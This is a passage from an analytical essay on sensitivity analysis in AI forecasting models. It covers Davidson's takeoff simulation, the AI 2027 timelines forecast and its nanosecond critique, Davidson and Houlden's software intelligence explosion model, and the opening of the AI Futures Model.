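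The same thing happens in the two-parameter model. The product *F* × *u* takes the values 2, 6, 8 and 24, and its correlation with arrival is −0.98. Squaring this gives 0.95, although the interaction accounts for only a sixth of the variance. The correlation also depends on how the modeller records the speed-up. If the modeller records the extra speed, *u* − 1, instead of *u*, the correlation between *F* × (*u* − 1) and arrival is exactly −1.

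Removing the main effects solves the problem. If the two inputs are independent, the modeller can do this by subtracting the mean from each before multiplying. In the example with the sum, the correlation then falls to zero. In the two-parameter model, the products of the centred values are 3, −3, −3 and 3, and their correlation with arrival is −0.41. The square of this correlation is one sixth, which equals the interaction share.

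If the inputs depend on each other, centring is not enough, and the modeller should put both parameters and their product into one regression. For the two-parameter model, the product's coefficient is −0.25 years. Multiplying this by the four-OOM change in *F* and the change of 3 in *u* gives the interaction, −3 years. If the effects are curved, the regression should also include the square of each parameter, because the coefficient on the product of two related inputs can otherwise reflect the curvature.

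With 30 parameters, a regression that includes a constant, each parameter, its square and the product of every pair has 496 coefficients. A simulation of 1,000 runs provides only about two runs per coefficient, which is too few for reliable estimates, while Davidson's 10,000 runs provide about 20. Even with 10,000 runs, if none of the 435 pairs interacted, about 22 of them would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, so the modeller should confirm the largest interactions with new runs.

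The raw correlation of a product can still be useful for prediction. In the two-parameter model, *F* × *u* alone predicts arrival almost perfectly, which would help someone who wants a simple summary of the model. But the correlation does not measure how much one parameter changes the effect of the other.

### The costs compared

These are the costs for 30 parameters, with 1,000 draws or rows where a method needs them:

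| Method | Number of runs | Runs for *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, two alternatives each | 2*k* + 1 | 61 |
| Morris screening, 20 paths | 20(*k* + 1) | 620 |
| Correlations and regression | *N*, or none if a simulation exists | 1,000 or 0 |
| First-order and total shares | *N*(*k* + 2) | 32,000 |
| The same, with a share for every pair | *N*(2*k* + 2) | 62,000 |
| Average effects, two values each | 2*kN* | 60,000 |
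| Average interactions for every pair | 2*k*(*k* − 1)*N* | 1,740,000 |

Davidson had already run the model 10,000 times, so asking for 32,000 runs was reasonable. Only the average interactions look impractical to compute, and a modeller could compute them just for the pairs of parameters with the largest shares.

### Parameters that depend on each other

Several of these methods assume that parameters are independent. They are not independent in Davidson's simulation, because a low training requirement rules out a wide FLOP gap. Sampling the two separately will produce some runs in which AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks years ago.

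Paired samples have the same problem, because replacing one column of B breaks the link between that parameter and the others. The modeller could redraw the other parameters to fit the new value, but the comparison would then show an association rather than the effect of changing one parameter alone.

A simple solution is to treat linked parameters as a group. The modeller replaces the requirement and the gap together and reports one share for both, which also saves 1,000 runs. This works only if the group is independent of everything outside it. Davidson also linked the growth of investment to the requirement, so the group would have to include several investment parameters. It might then explain most of the variance, and the modeller couldn't tell which parameter was responsible.

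The modeller can also express the gap as a fraction of the distance from today's largest run to AGI, then draw that fraction independently of the requirement without creating impossible combinations. This changes the question, however, because raising the requirement now also widens the gap.

Shapley effects divide the variance among individual parameters even when they are dependent. Suppose the modeller learns the true values one by one, in some order. Each new value explains some more of the variance, and the modeller credits that increase to the parameter just learned. A parameter's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders, as a fraction of the total variance. It gets credit for whatever it reveals about the others if it comes early, but only for what they haven't already revealed if it comes late.

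Thirty parameters have about 3 × 10³² possible orders, so the modeller has to sample them. At each step along an order, the modeller fixes the parameters learned so far, draws the others a few times, and measures how much the output still varies. With 1,000 random orders, 29 intermediate steps and three runs per step, this takes 87,000 runs, plus another 1,000 to estimate the total variance. Drawing the remaining parameters to fit the fixed ones is difficult because Davidson's simulation redraws combinations that conflict with what AI could already do, which leaves no simple formula for those draws.

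A parameter can have a nonzero Shapley effect even if it does nothing in the model's equations. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal and the output is the first input. Whichever input you learn first tells you the output exactly, so each has a Shapley effect of one half, although the second isn't used to compute the output. This is a reasonable description of where the uncertainty comes from.

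### Runs that do not arrive by 2100

Davidson's simulation stops in 2100, and about 11% of its runs have not reached full automation by then. The mean arrival date therefore depends on what the modeller does with those runs. The published mean is 2051.5, and the published percentiles suggest that it counts them as arriving in about 2100. Other choices would give different answers:

| Runs that miss 2100 | Mean arrival | Median arrival |
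|---|---|---|
| Count as 2100 | 2051.5 | 2043.3 |
| Count as 2200 | 2062.5 | 2043.3 |
| Leave out | 2045.5 | about 2041 |

The mean moves by 17 years across the three rows, and the median moves by about two. If fewer than half the runs miss the cutoff, the median doesn't depend on the date the modeller invents for those runs.

A cutoff also distorts correlations. Suppose someone runs the two-parameter model for only nine years. Both runs without a speed-up would arrive after ten years, so they miss the cutoff.

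| Late runs | Correlation of *F* with arrival | Correlation of *u* with arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the true dates | −0.41 | −0.82 |
| Count as nine years | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| Leave out | −1 | none, because *u* is always 4 |

Leaving out the late runs gives the worst result. The speed-up matters more than *F*, but its effect disappears from the analysis because the speed-up determines which runs are in the file.

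Rank correlations avoid part of this problem. If the late runs stay in the file, they rank last whether the modeller enters 2100 or 2200 as their arrival date, so the choice doesn't affect the correlation. In this example the rank correlations are −0.24 for *F* and −0.94 for *u*, with or without the cutoff. The cutoff doesn't change them because the two late runs arrive at the same time anyway. In Davidson's simulation, the cutoff ties a run that would arrive in 2105 with one that would never arrive, and ranking the runs can't recover the difference.

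A modeller can also replace the arrival date with a yes-or-no output, such as whether AGI arrives by 2050. Every run then has a definite answer, so the methods above work without invented dates. The average effect becomes a change in probability. But the ranking of parameters depends on the cutoff date. In the two-parameter model, *u* alone determines whether AGI arrives within nine years, while arrival within six years requires both a high *F* and a high *u*, and the two parameters have equal effects on its probability. Using several cutoff dates would show whether a parameter matters for early arrival but not for late arrival.

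Medians are less convenient for measuring sensitivity than for summarising a forecast. If the modeller fixes the training requirement at a very high value, more than half the runs may put arrival after 2100, and the median is then known only to be "after 2100". A median also can't be divided into shares the way variance can, because variance shares depend on means and squared distances.

The cutoff also affects takeoff durations, because Davidson reports them only for runs that reach full automation by 2100. Their median is 2.9 years, but the median over all runs would be about 3.5 if every excluded run had a long takeoff and about 2.4 if every one had a short takeoff. The true figure is probably closer to 3.5. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says he finds it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a training requirement of at least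 10³⁸ FLOP, and runs with such high requirements are among the most likely to miss 2100. Excluding them removes many of the slowest takeoffs and probably weakens the correlation between takeoff duration and the training requirement, which he ranks first among the parameters.

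## The AI 2027 timelines model: why the starting point seemed not to matter

Davidson's model starts from the computation needed to train AGI, whereas the forecast behind *AI 2027* starts from what AI systems could already do in early 2025. Surprisingly, the most likely arrival date hardly moved when a critic lowered that starting level by more than ten orders of magnitude. This was because of a different parameter, the shape of future growth.

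### From a time horizon to a date

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This milestone is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the arrival date in two ways. The simpler one extends METR's trend in time horizons, using horizons at an 80% success rate. These are Eli Lifland's inputs:

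| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | none (a single value) |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |
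| Speed-up of algorithmic progress at the milestone | 8.5-fold | 2.5-fold to 40-fold |

The horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Going from 15 minutes to ten years is therefore an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings.

Lifland gives a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. He gives another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

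These times assume that research continues at its 2024 pace. The model then shortens them because AI speeds up algorithmic research, by about 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the milestone. Algorithms account for half of progress and computing power for the other half, which AI does not speed up. If *m* is the speed-up at a given point, then

calendar time = time at the 2024 pace × average of 2 ÷ (1 + *m*) along the way

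The speed-up depends on the *fraction* of the distance covered, so it shortens long and short forecasts in the same proportion. At Lifland's median values, covering the distance takes about 52% of the calendar time it would take at the 2024 pace. Even the "exponential" runs are therefore superexponential in calendar time.

Part of that reduction came from a bug. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) explain in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the speed-up at the halfway point was 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. With the intended formula, calendar time is about 65% of what it would be at the 2024 pace. They found that fixing the bug alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months.

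### The nanosecond test

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the forecast. It included a test by an online commenter, who had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and left everything else the same. The most likely date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The commenter concluded that the forecast hardly depended on what AI could currently do.

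Lifland objected that the medians in the commenter's chart were very different, ranging from 2027 to 2035. He thought the most likely dates were similar because he expected growth in investment and research staff to slow around 2029.

The commenter then kept only the superexponential runs and compared starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, and the dates barely changed. Others pointed out that a forecast starting from 15 nanoseconds still gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within about a year. Lifland conceded that this was probably wrong. He had set the probability of superexponential growth with present-day AI in mind, and would have set it much lower for systems with a far shorter horizon.

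Both sides had described the output correctly. The median moved by eight years, while the most likely date and the results of the superexponential runs hardly changed.

### Why extra doublings add so little time

If the first doubling takes a time *t* and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

*t* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*t* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

If the first doubling takes time *t*, 10 doublings take 6.5*t*, 20 take 8.8*t* and 30 take 9.6*t*. The total never exceeds 10*t*, however many doublings there are. Under exponential growth, the same numbers of doublings would take 10*t*, 20*t* and 30*t*, and the total would grow without limit.

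If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, wherever it started. As titotal pointed out, even a curve that started at a nanosecond would reach a trillion years before the end of 2029.

The next table applies the formula to the starting horizons in the dispute, with a target of ten working years. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the smaller adjustments.

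| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Years, superexponential | Years, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 3.7 | 19.5 |

Across these rows, the arrival date moves by one year under superexponential growth and by 15 years under exponential growth. Under superexponential growth, a lower starting point adds doublings, but the first one still takes 4.5 months, so the extra ones come at the end, where they are shortest. The 17th doubling takes 25 days and the 52nd takes about 15 hours.

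The target horizon has a similarly weak effect, because only its ratio to the starting horizon matters. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of only 1.5 months, about an eightieth of Lifland's ten years. That difference changes the arrival date by 28 months under exponential growth and 8 months under superexponential growth. This is partly why both forecasters got a median of 2027 despite their disagreement about the target.

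The speed-up from AI research roughly halves all of these differences. In the exponential column, the range shrinks from 15 years to about eight.

### What a mixed forecast hides

The published forecast pools the growth shapes, so its response to the starting point depends on which summary number a reader looks at. A small simulation shows how. It draws a growth shape with Lifland's probabilities and a first doubling time from a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 4.5 months and 80% of draws between 2.4 and 8.5. The target stays at ten working years, and the simulation again leaves out the speed-up. The results are in years from the start:

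| Starting horizon | Most likely | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 15 milliseconds | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 36 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 2.9 | 2.5 | 11.0 | over 100 |

The peak of the distribution comes from the superexponential runs, which are bunched closely together, while the others are spread over many years. The peak therefore stays where it is when the starting point changes. The 10th percentile also falls among the superexponential runs. Lifland expects a slowdown around 2029, but the simulation doesn't include one, so it isn't needed to explain why the peak stays in place.

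Superexponential runs make up only 45% of the total, so the first half of runs to arrive includes some exponential ones. With a start of 15 nanoseconds, nearly all the superexponential runs arrive first, and the median falls about a ninth of the way through the exponential runs. Lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds delays the exponential runs, which delays the median by 6.3 years. If the superexponential probability were 55%, with the extra ten points taken from the exponential runs, the same change would delay the median by 2.7 years.

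As a rough check, multiplying the first median by 52% gives September 2027, close to the published median of August 2027. The same calculation gives early 2031 for the nanosecond case, well before the 2035 in the commenter's chart. Part of that gap probably comes from the slowdown, which the calculation leaves out.

The mean is even less informative. With the first doubling fixed at 4.5 months, lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 milliseconds delays arrival by half a year in the superexponential case, six years in the exponential case and 63 years in the subexponential case. The weighted average is nine years, which is not close to any of the three. About two thirds of it comes from the subexponential case, which has a 10% probability.

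The effect of the starting horizon depends on the growth shape, and reporting each shape separately shows this most directly. Readers can then use the results for the shape they accept. The starting point matters a lot if growth is exponential, but if growth is superexponential, better measurements of today's horizon would barely improve this forecast, and the first doubling time deserves more attention.

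In May 2025, Lifland added an appendix to his and Jurkovic's paper with a partial version of this comparison. It charts the forecast with and without superexponential growth, and with and without the speed-up from AI research. Lifland later said that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, even if they were very confident that horizons would not grow superexponentially on their own.

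### Should the starting point move alone?

Lifland and Kokotajlo accept the arithmetic but dispute the test. They think the ease of doubling the horizon depends on how capable AI already is, so under superexponential growth, a system with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time. They recommend shifting the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

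A starting horizon of 15 milliseconds is 15.9 doublings below 15 minutes. On the shifted curve, each doubling takes longer than the one after it, so the first would take about 24 months. Reaching 15 minutes would take 16 years, and the superhuman coder would arrive after 19 years instead of 3.6. Under exponential growth, it would arrive after 12 years. So on the shifted curve, the superexponential forecast is more sensitive to the starting horizon than the exponential one.

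Changing only the starting horizon is still reasonable if the question is about measurement error. If METR's tests overstated every system's horizon by the same factor, the measured doubling time would still be right, and only the starting level would need correcting. Such an error might be a factor of two, rather than 60 billion. Halving the start to 7.5 minutes delays arrival by 0.8 months if nothing else changes, by 4.5 months under exponential growth and by 5 months on the shifted curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that adding uncertainty about the starting horizon would not much affect their forecast, and they are right for errors of this size.

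The nanosecond test is more useful as a check on the equations. It showed that the model applied the same superexponential curve to any starting level, which its makers did not believe was right. In the May 2025 update, Lifland lowered the initial chance of superexponential growth to 25% and made it rise as the horizon gets longer. That change delayed the median by five months.

A delayed start to superexponential growth also restores much of the sensitivity to the starting point. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months each until the horizon reaches one working week, then begin to shorten. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the superhuman coder arrives after five years. Starting at 15 milliseconds adds six years, as much as under exponential growth, because all the additional doublings come before the shortening begins.

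### How well the evidence supports the growth shape

Past data provide little evidence about which shape is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one projected an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that many curves fit, and they base their case mainly on two conceptual arguments.

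One argument for superexponential growth comes from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people take to do them. An AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build it, the horizon's growth must become superexponential at some point. The other argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on many separate pieces of knowledge. Improving the general skills should therefore help with a wide range of long tasks.

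Both arguments are stronger for long horizons than for 15-minute ones. Lifland's intuition is that substantial superexponential growth begins at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. The published curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones when compared with his estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings, which he made without checking what they implied. Even so, he and Kokotajlo now think superexponential growth deserved more than 45% probability, and they kept the same type of curve in the successor model, with each doubling 8% easier than the last at the median.

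titotal doubts the curve at long horizons too. On the median settings, going from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 takes about five weeks, even before any speed-up from AI research. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so titotal asks what would cause the improvement. The argument from general skills gives a possible answer, but nobody has measured how fast those skills improve at such horizons. More recently, Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, judged that horizons at a 50% success rate were already growing superexponentially. That is some support for the curve, although the forecast uses the stricter 80% rate.

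The rate at which doublings shorten was also a single value in the original model. With a 15-minute starting point, arrival takes 4.2 years at a rate of 5%, 3.1 years at 10% and 2.3 years at 15%. Yet when Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a distribution, the median moved by only one month. Higher and lower rates move the date in opposite directions, so spreading the values around 10% can leave the median almost unchanged even if the date depends heavily on the rate.

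## Davidson and Houlden's software model: a threshold that governs takeoff speed

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses *r*, the returns to research effort, to calculate how fast successive doublings shorten, whereas Lifland assumed that rate in the *AI 2027* forecast. The simulation begins when AI takes over all the research at an AI company, so it forecasts how fast progress goes after that point, but not the arrival date. As in the general law, progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below.

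### What the model simulates

At the start, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. From then on, the supply of chips stays fixed and only software improves. Software here means every source of AI progress except computing power, including algorithms and training data. Better software gives the company more research labour, which improves the software further.

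Forethought reports the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. It assumes that software has been doubling every three months and that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so one year of AI progress takes two years' worth of software improvement, or eight doublings.

| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
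|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software (years of AI progress) | 6 to 16 | 11 | uniform |
| Gain from parallel research, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | log-uniform |

A log-uniform distribution gives equal ratios equal probability, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The paper treats *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles, as a minor input.

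The estimates of the initial speed-up come mostly from surveys and simple calculations. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on how the question was asked, and an economic formula gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier improvements.

The distance to the limits is more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore gain about four OOMs, which they widen to a range of two to six. They add another four to ten OOMs for improvements on human learning, such as better-chosen data and direct communication between copies. Effective compute has recently grown by about one OOM a year, so they treat the total of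 6 to 16 OOMs as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that software doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research input doubles. One doubling of software then requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much input as the one before. Meanwhile, AI researchers supply that input twice as fast, because software has doubled. The time for each doubling is therefore multiplied by

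2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This factor is 0.71 at *r* = 2, exactly 1 at *r* = 1 and 2 at *r* = 0.5.

The paper's equation has the same threshold but a weaker response on either side of it:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

The simple derivation assumes that doubling labour doubles the pace of progress, so *p* is 1. In the paper, doubling labour multiplies the pace by only 2^*p*, a 23% increase at the median *p*, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get no extra chips for experiments. Since *r* is the ratio of the two effects, a lower *p* at the same *r* means that the difficulty of finding improvements also grows more slowly. At *p* = 0.3, the three factors become 0.90, 1 and 1.23.

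The next table shows how long 50 doublings take, measured in lengths of the first doubling, if *r* never changes:

| *r* | 50 doublings, *p* = 1 | 50 doublings, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 575 | 93 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 33 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 10 |

A small change in *r* near one matters because it applies to every doubling. With *p* = 1, raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 makes 10 doublings twice as fast and 50 doublings 37 times as fast. With *p* = 0.3, the same change makes 50 doublings less than three times as fast. A forecaster who knows only which side of the threshold *r* falls on can tell whether progress will speed up or slow down, but not by how much.

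The same issue affects a newer calculation by Chan and colleagues. They average estimates by Ho and Whitfill from three areas of AI research, get an *r* of about 1.4, and find that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But their equation leaves out limits on compute and implies a *p* of 1.4, so each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. With Forethought's *p* of 0.3 and the same *r*, each doubling would take only 6% less time, and a tenfold acceleration would need about 40 doublings instead of 8.5.

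### How well anyone knows which side *r* is on

The range for *r* gives a 58% probability that it exceeds one. Forethought starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software and makes five adjustments. Leaving out any one of them changes the median considerably:

| Adjustment | *r* after it | Final *r* without it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains also allow more capable AI | 2.8 | 0.6 |
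| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | 1.6 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Without either of the two upward adjustments, the median *r* would be below one, so progress would slow down from the start. The adjustment for more capable AI doubles *r* and depends on converting better AI into an equivalent number of extra copies. An appendix avoids this conversion by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI. That gives an *r* of about 1 to 2, but the authors do not rerun the simulation with this range.

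Later evidence has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90% intervals include values below one. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates may be too high because they come from years when compute grew quickly. Some of the progress credited to research may have needed the extra compute. Estimates that mostly cover the main training run could instead be too low, because they miss improvements made after it.

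### Why the limits matter more when *r* is high

In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates only over the first 1 − 1/*r* of the distance to the limit, where *r* is the starting value. If the limit is 11 years' worth of progress away, a starting *r* of 1.2 gives 1.8 years' worth of accelerating progress, while 2.4 gives 6.4 years' worth. If *r* starts below one, progress never accelerates, however distant the limit.

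Solving a continuous version of the paper's equations shows how much this matters for the total gain. These are the years of AI progress in the first calendar year, with the initial speed-up and *p* at their medians:

| Starting *r* | Limit 6 years away | Limit 11 years away | Limit 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.4 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 14.6 |

Moving the limit from 6 to 16 years away adds nearly nine years at *r* = 2.4 but almost nothing at *r* = 0.6, because there progress slows long before it reaches the limit. Better estimates of the limit would therefore mainly help someone who already thinks *r* is well above one.

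Falling returns also smooth out the threshold. With the limit at 11 years, a starting *r* of exactly one gives 3.0 years of progress in the first year, and this total rises steadily as the starting *r* goes from below one to above it.

### The simulation results

Forethought draws the four inputs at random and reports how often a given amount of progress fits into a year or into four months. The table includes two variants of the model:

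| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The 57% depends heavily on the range for *r*. With the other inputs at their medians, three years of progress in the first year requires an *r* of about one, and the probability of drawing a higher value is 58%. The match between 57% and 58% is partly a coincidence, since a different median speed-up would change the *r* required.

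A footnote to the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* compares these results with *AI 2027*, whose median forecast implies roughly six years of progress in eight months. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

### The published sensitivity tests

The paper charts three tests, each varying one parameter while the others stay at their defaults. The tests compare initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32; *r* values of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4; and limits 7, 10.5 and 14 years away. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole path run twice as fast, while a higher *r* makes progress accelerate faster and for longer. A more distant limit lets progress continue to a higher level.

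The charts do not rank the inputs. Moving each one across its full range in the continuous version gives a ranking for progress in the first year:

| Input moved | Range | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 |

The two variants test the model's structure. The retraining variant accounts for companies having to train new systems from scratch, and for training having to get shorter as progress accelerates. Each time the pace of progress doubles, one extra doubling of software goes towards halving the training time. At an *r* of 2.5, doubling the pace already takes five or six doublings of software, so one more makes little difference.

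The gradual variant spreads the initial speed-up over five years. Because it starts earlier, when more improvements remain to be found, Davidson and Houlden also raise the median *r* to 1.7 and the median limit from 11 years to 14. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 18% to 32%. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson explains that the gradual start alone would make takeoff *slower*. The probability rises because the new inputs more than offset this effect.

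Davidson reported another test in those comments after a reader found an arithmetic mistake in the upper estimate of the limits. He raised the highest possible gain over human learning from 10 OOMs to 16, widening that input's distribution while the others still varied. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points, because that much progress requires a distant limit as well as a high *r*.

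Another commenter asked why the individual guesses behind the limits stop at factors such as 30 or 300 rather than a million. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range. He still thought the estimates were somewhat informative, because ten years of progress means about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency, far more than researchers have measured in AI so far.

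The paper gives no average effects, correlations or variance shares.

### What independent sampling assumes

The simulation draws all four inputs independently, even though *r* depends on *p*. In this model *r* = *p*/β, where β is the parameter in the law of research progress that sets how fast improvements get harder to find. Changing *p* while holding *r* fixed therefore also changes β.

That is why *p* came last in the ranking. If β instead stays at its median of 0.25, raising *p* from 0.15 to 0.6 also raises *r* from 0.6 to 2.4, and progress in the first year rises from 2.0 years to 10.0 rather than from 4.2 to 4.4.

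Forethought defends sampling *r* and *p* separately because the best evidence is about *r*, which researchers can estimate by comparing the growth of software with the growth of research labour, without estimating *p* or β. If *r* is 2 on that evidence, a higher *p* should mean a higher β. This is a good reason, but it means the ranking describes uncertainty given what is known about *r* and does not show what would happen if companies found a way to run more research in parallel and nothing else changed.

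### The objection that experiments need compute

The main objection to the model is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so with 900 times as much labour, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The model includes this constraint by multiplying labour and compute, each with an exponent of one half. This gives an elasticity of substitution of one, so extra labour adds less and less, but enough of it can always make up for a shortage of chips.

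Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already considered the objection and concluded that workarounds could keep the feedback loop going. The later paper replies that companies have not been able to run more of the most valuable experiments as compute grew, because those experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which grew too. It adds that improvements made after the main training run depend less on large experiments.

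Davidson and Houlden still lower *r* from 4 to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, and from 3 to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger hardware to design algorithms for. Without these two cuts, the final median would be about 2.8 instead of 1.2. In the continuous version, the cuts reduce the first year's gain from more than ten years' worth of progress to 4.4. By their estimate, fixed compute removes more than half of the gain but leaves *r* just above the threshold, and a further cut of 17% would take it below.

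A survey for *AI 2027* offers some support for a modest effect. The researchers surveyed thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%, while Forethought's main equation gives 50%. But they were considering only a tenfold reduction in compute, whereas in the model, labour per unit of compute rises 900-fold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data from AI companies to test the assumption about substitution. In its baseline model, labour substitutes well for compute. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, meaning that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. The data are limited, and the two versions disagree on the most important question here, which is whether labour can substitute for compute.

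If the second version is right, lowering *r* is not enough to correct Forethought's model. If chips are already the constraint, the initial speed-up would be close to one, but the simulation never draws a value below two. With any elasticity below one, labour's contribution also shrinks as labour becomes more plentiful, so *r* would fall as AI researchers multiplied, even while software was still far from its limits.

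Independent sampling also understates this risk. Halving labour's exponent from 0.5 to 0.25, with β unchanged, lowers the initial speed-up in the paper's economic formula from 15 to about 4. It also halves both *p* and *r*, which takes *r* to 0.6. Together these changes cut the progress made in the first year from 5.6 years' worth to 1.3. The simulation samples the three values independently, although a single fact about experiments could lower all of them.

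Holding compute fixed could also make the forecast too cautious, since companies will probably keep adding chips. Davidson estimates that continued compute growth would make the later part of the acceleration two to three times as fast, so that ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He expects it to add much less to the year's total progress, because progress slows fairly quickly once *r* is below one. In the continuous version of the model, doubling the initial speed-up, which he suggests as a stand-in for doubling compute, raises first-year progress only from 4.4 to 5.7 years.

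## The AI Futures Model: one influential parameter among 33

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI already does all the research, so it gives no arrival date. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, covers the years before and after that point. METR counts 33 parameters in the model. The most disputed is how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, and changing it can move the arrival date by more than a decade.

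### Three stages

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach this point. It calculates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, matches that growth to the measured horizons, and extends the relationship until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. An S-shaped curve then gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute.

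The second stage automates research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model calculates research output as taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, which depends on coding labour and computing power. Because parallel work is inefficient, a hundred times as many coders do only about ten times as much work, and computing power increasingly limits what they can test. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, who Eli Lifland estimates gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.

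In the third stage AI improves itself without human researchers until it becomes superintelligent. The project defines superintelligence as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The equations are the same throughout, but different parameters matter in each stage:

| Stage | Main parameters |
|---|---|
| Automating coding | Present doubling time of the horizon; change in difficulty from one doubling to the next; horizon an Automated Coder needs; current coding speed-up |
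| Automating research taste | How far computing power limits experiments; AI's taste when the Automated Coder arrives; how quickly that taste improves |
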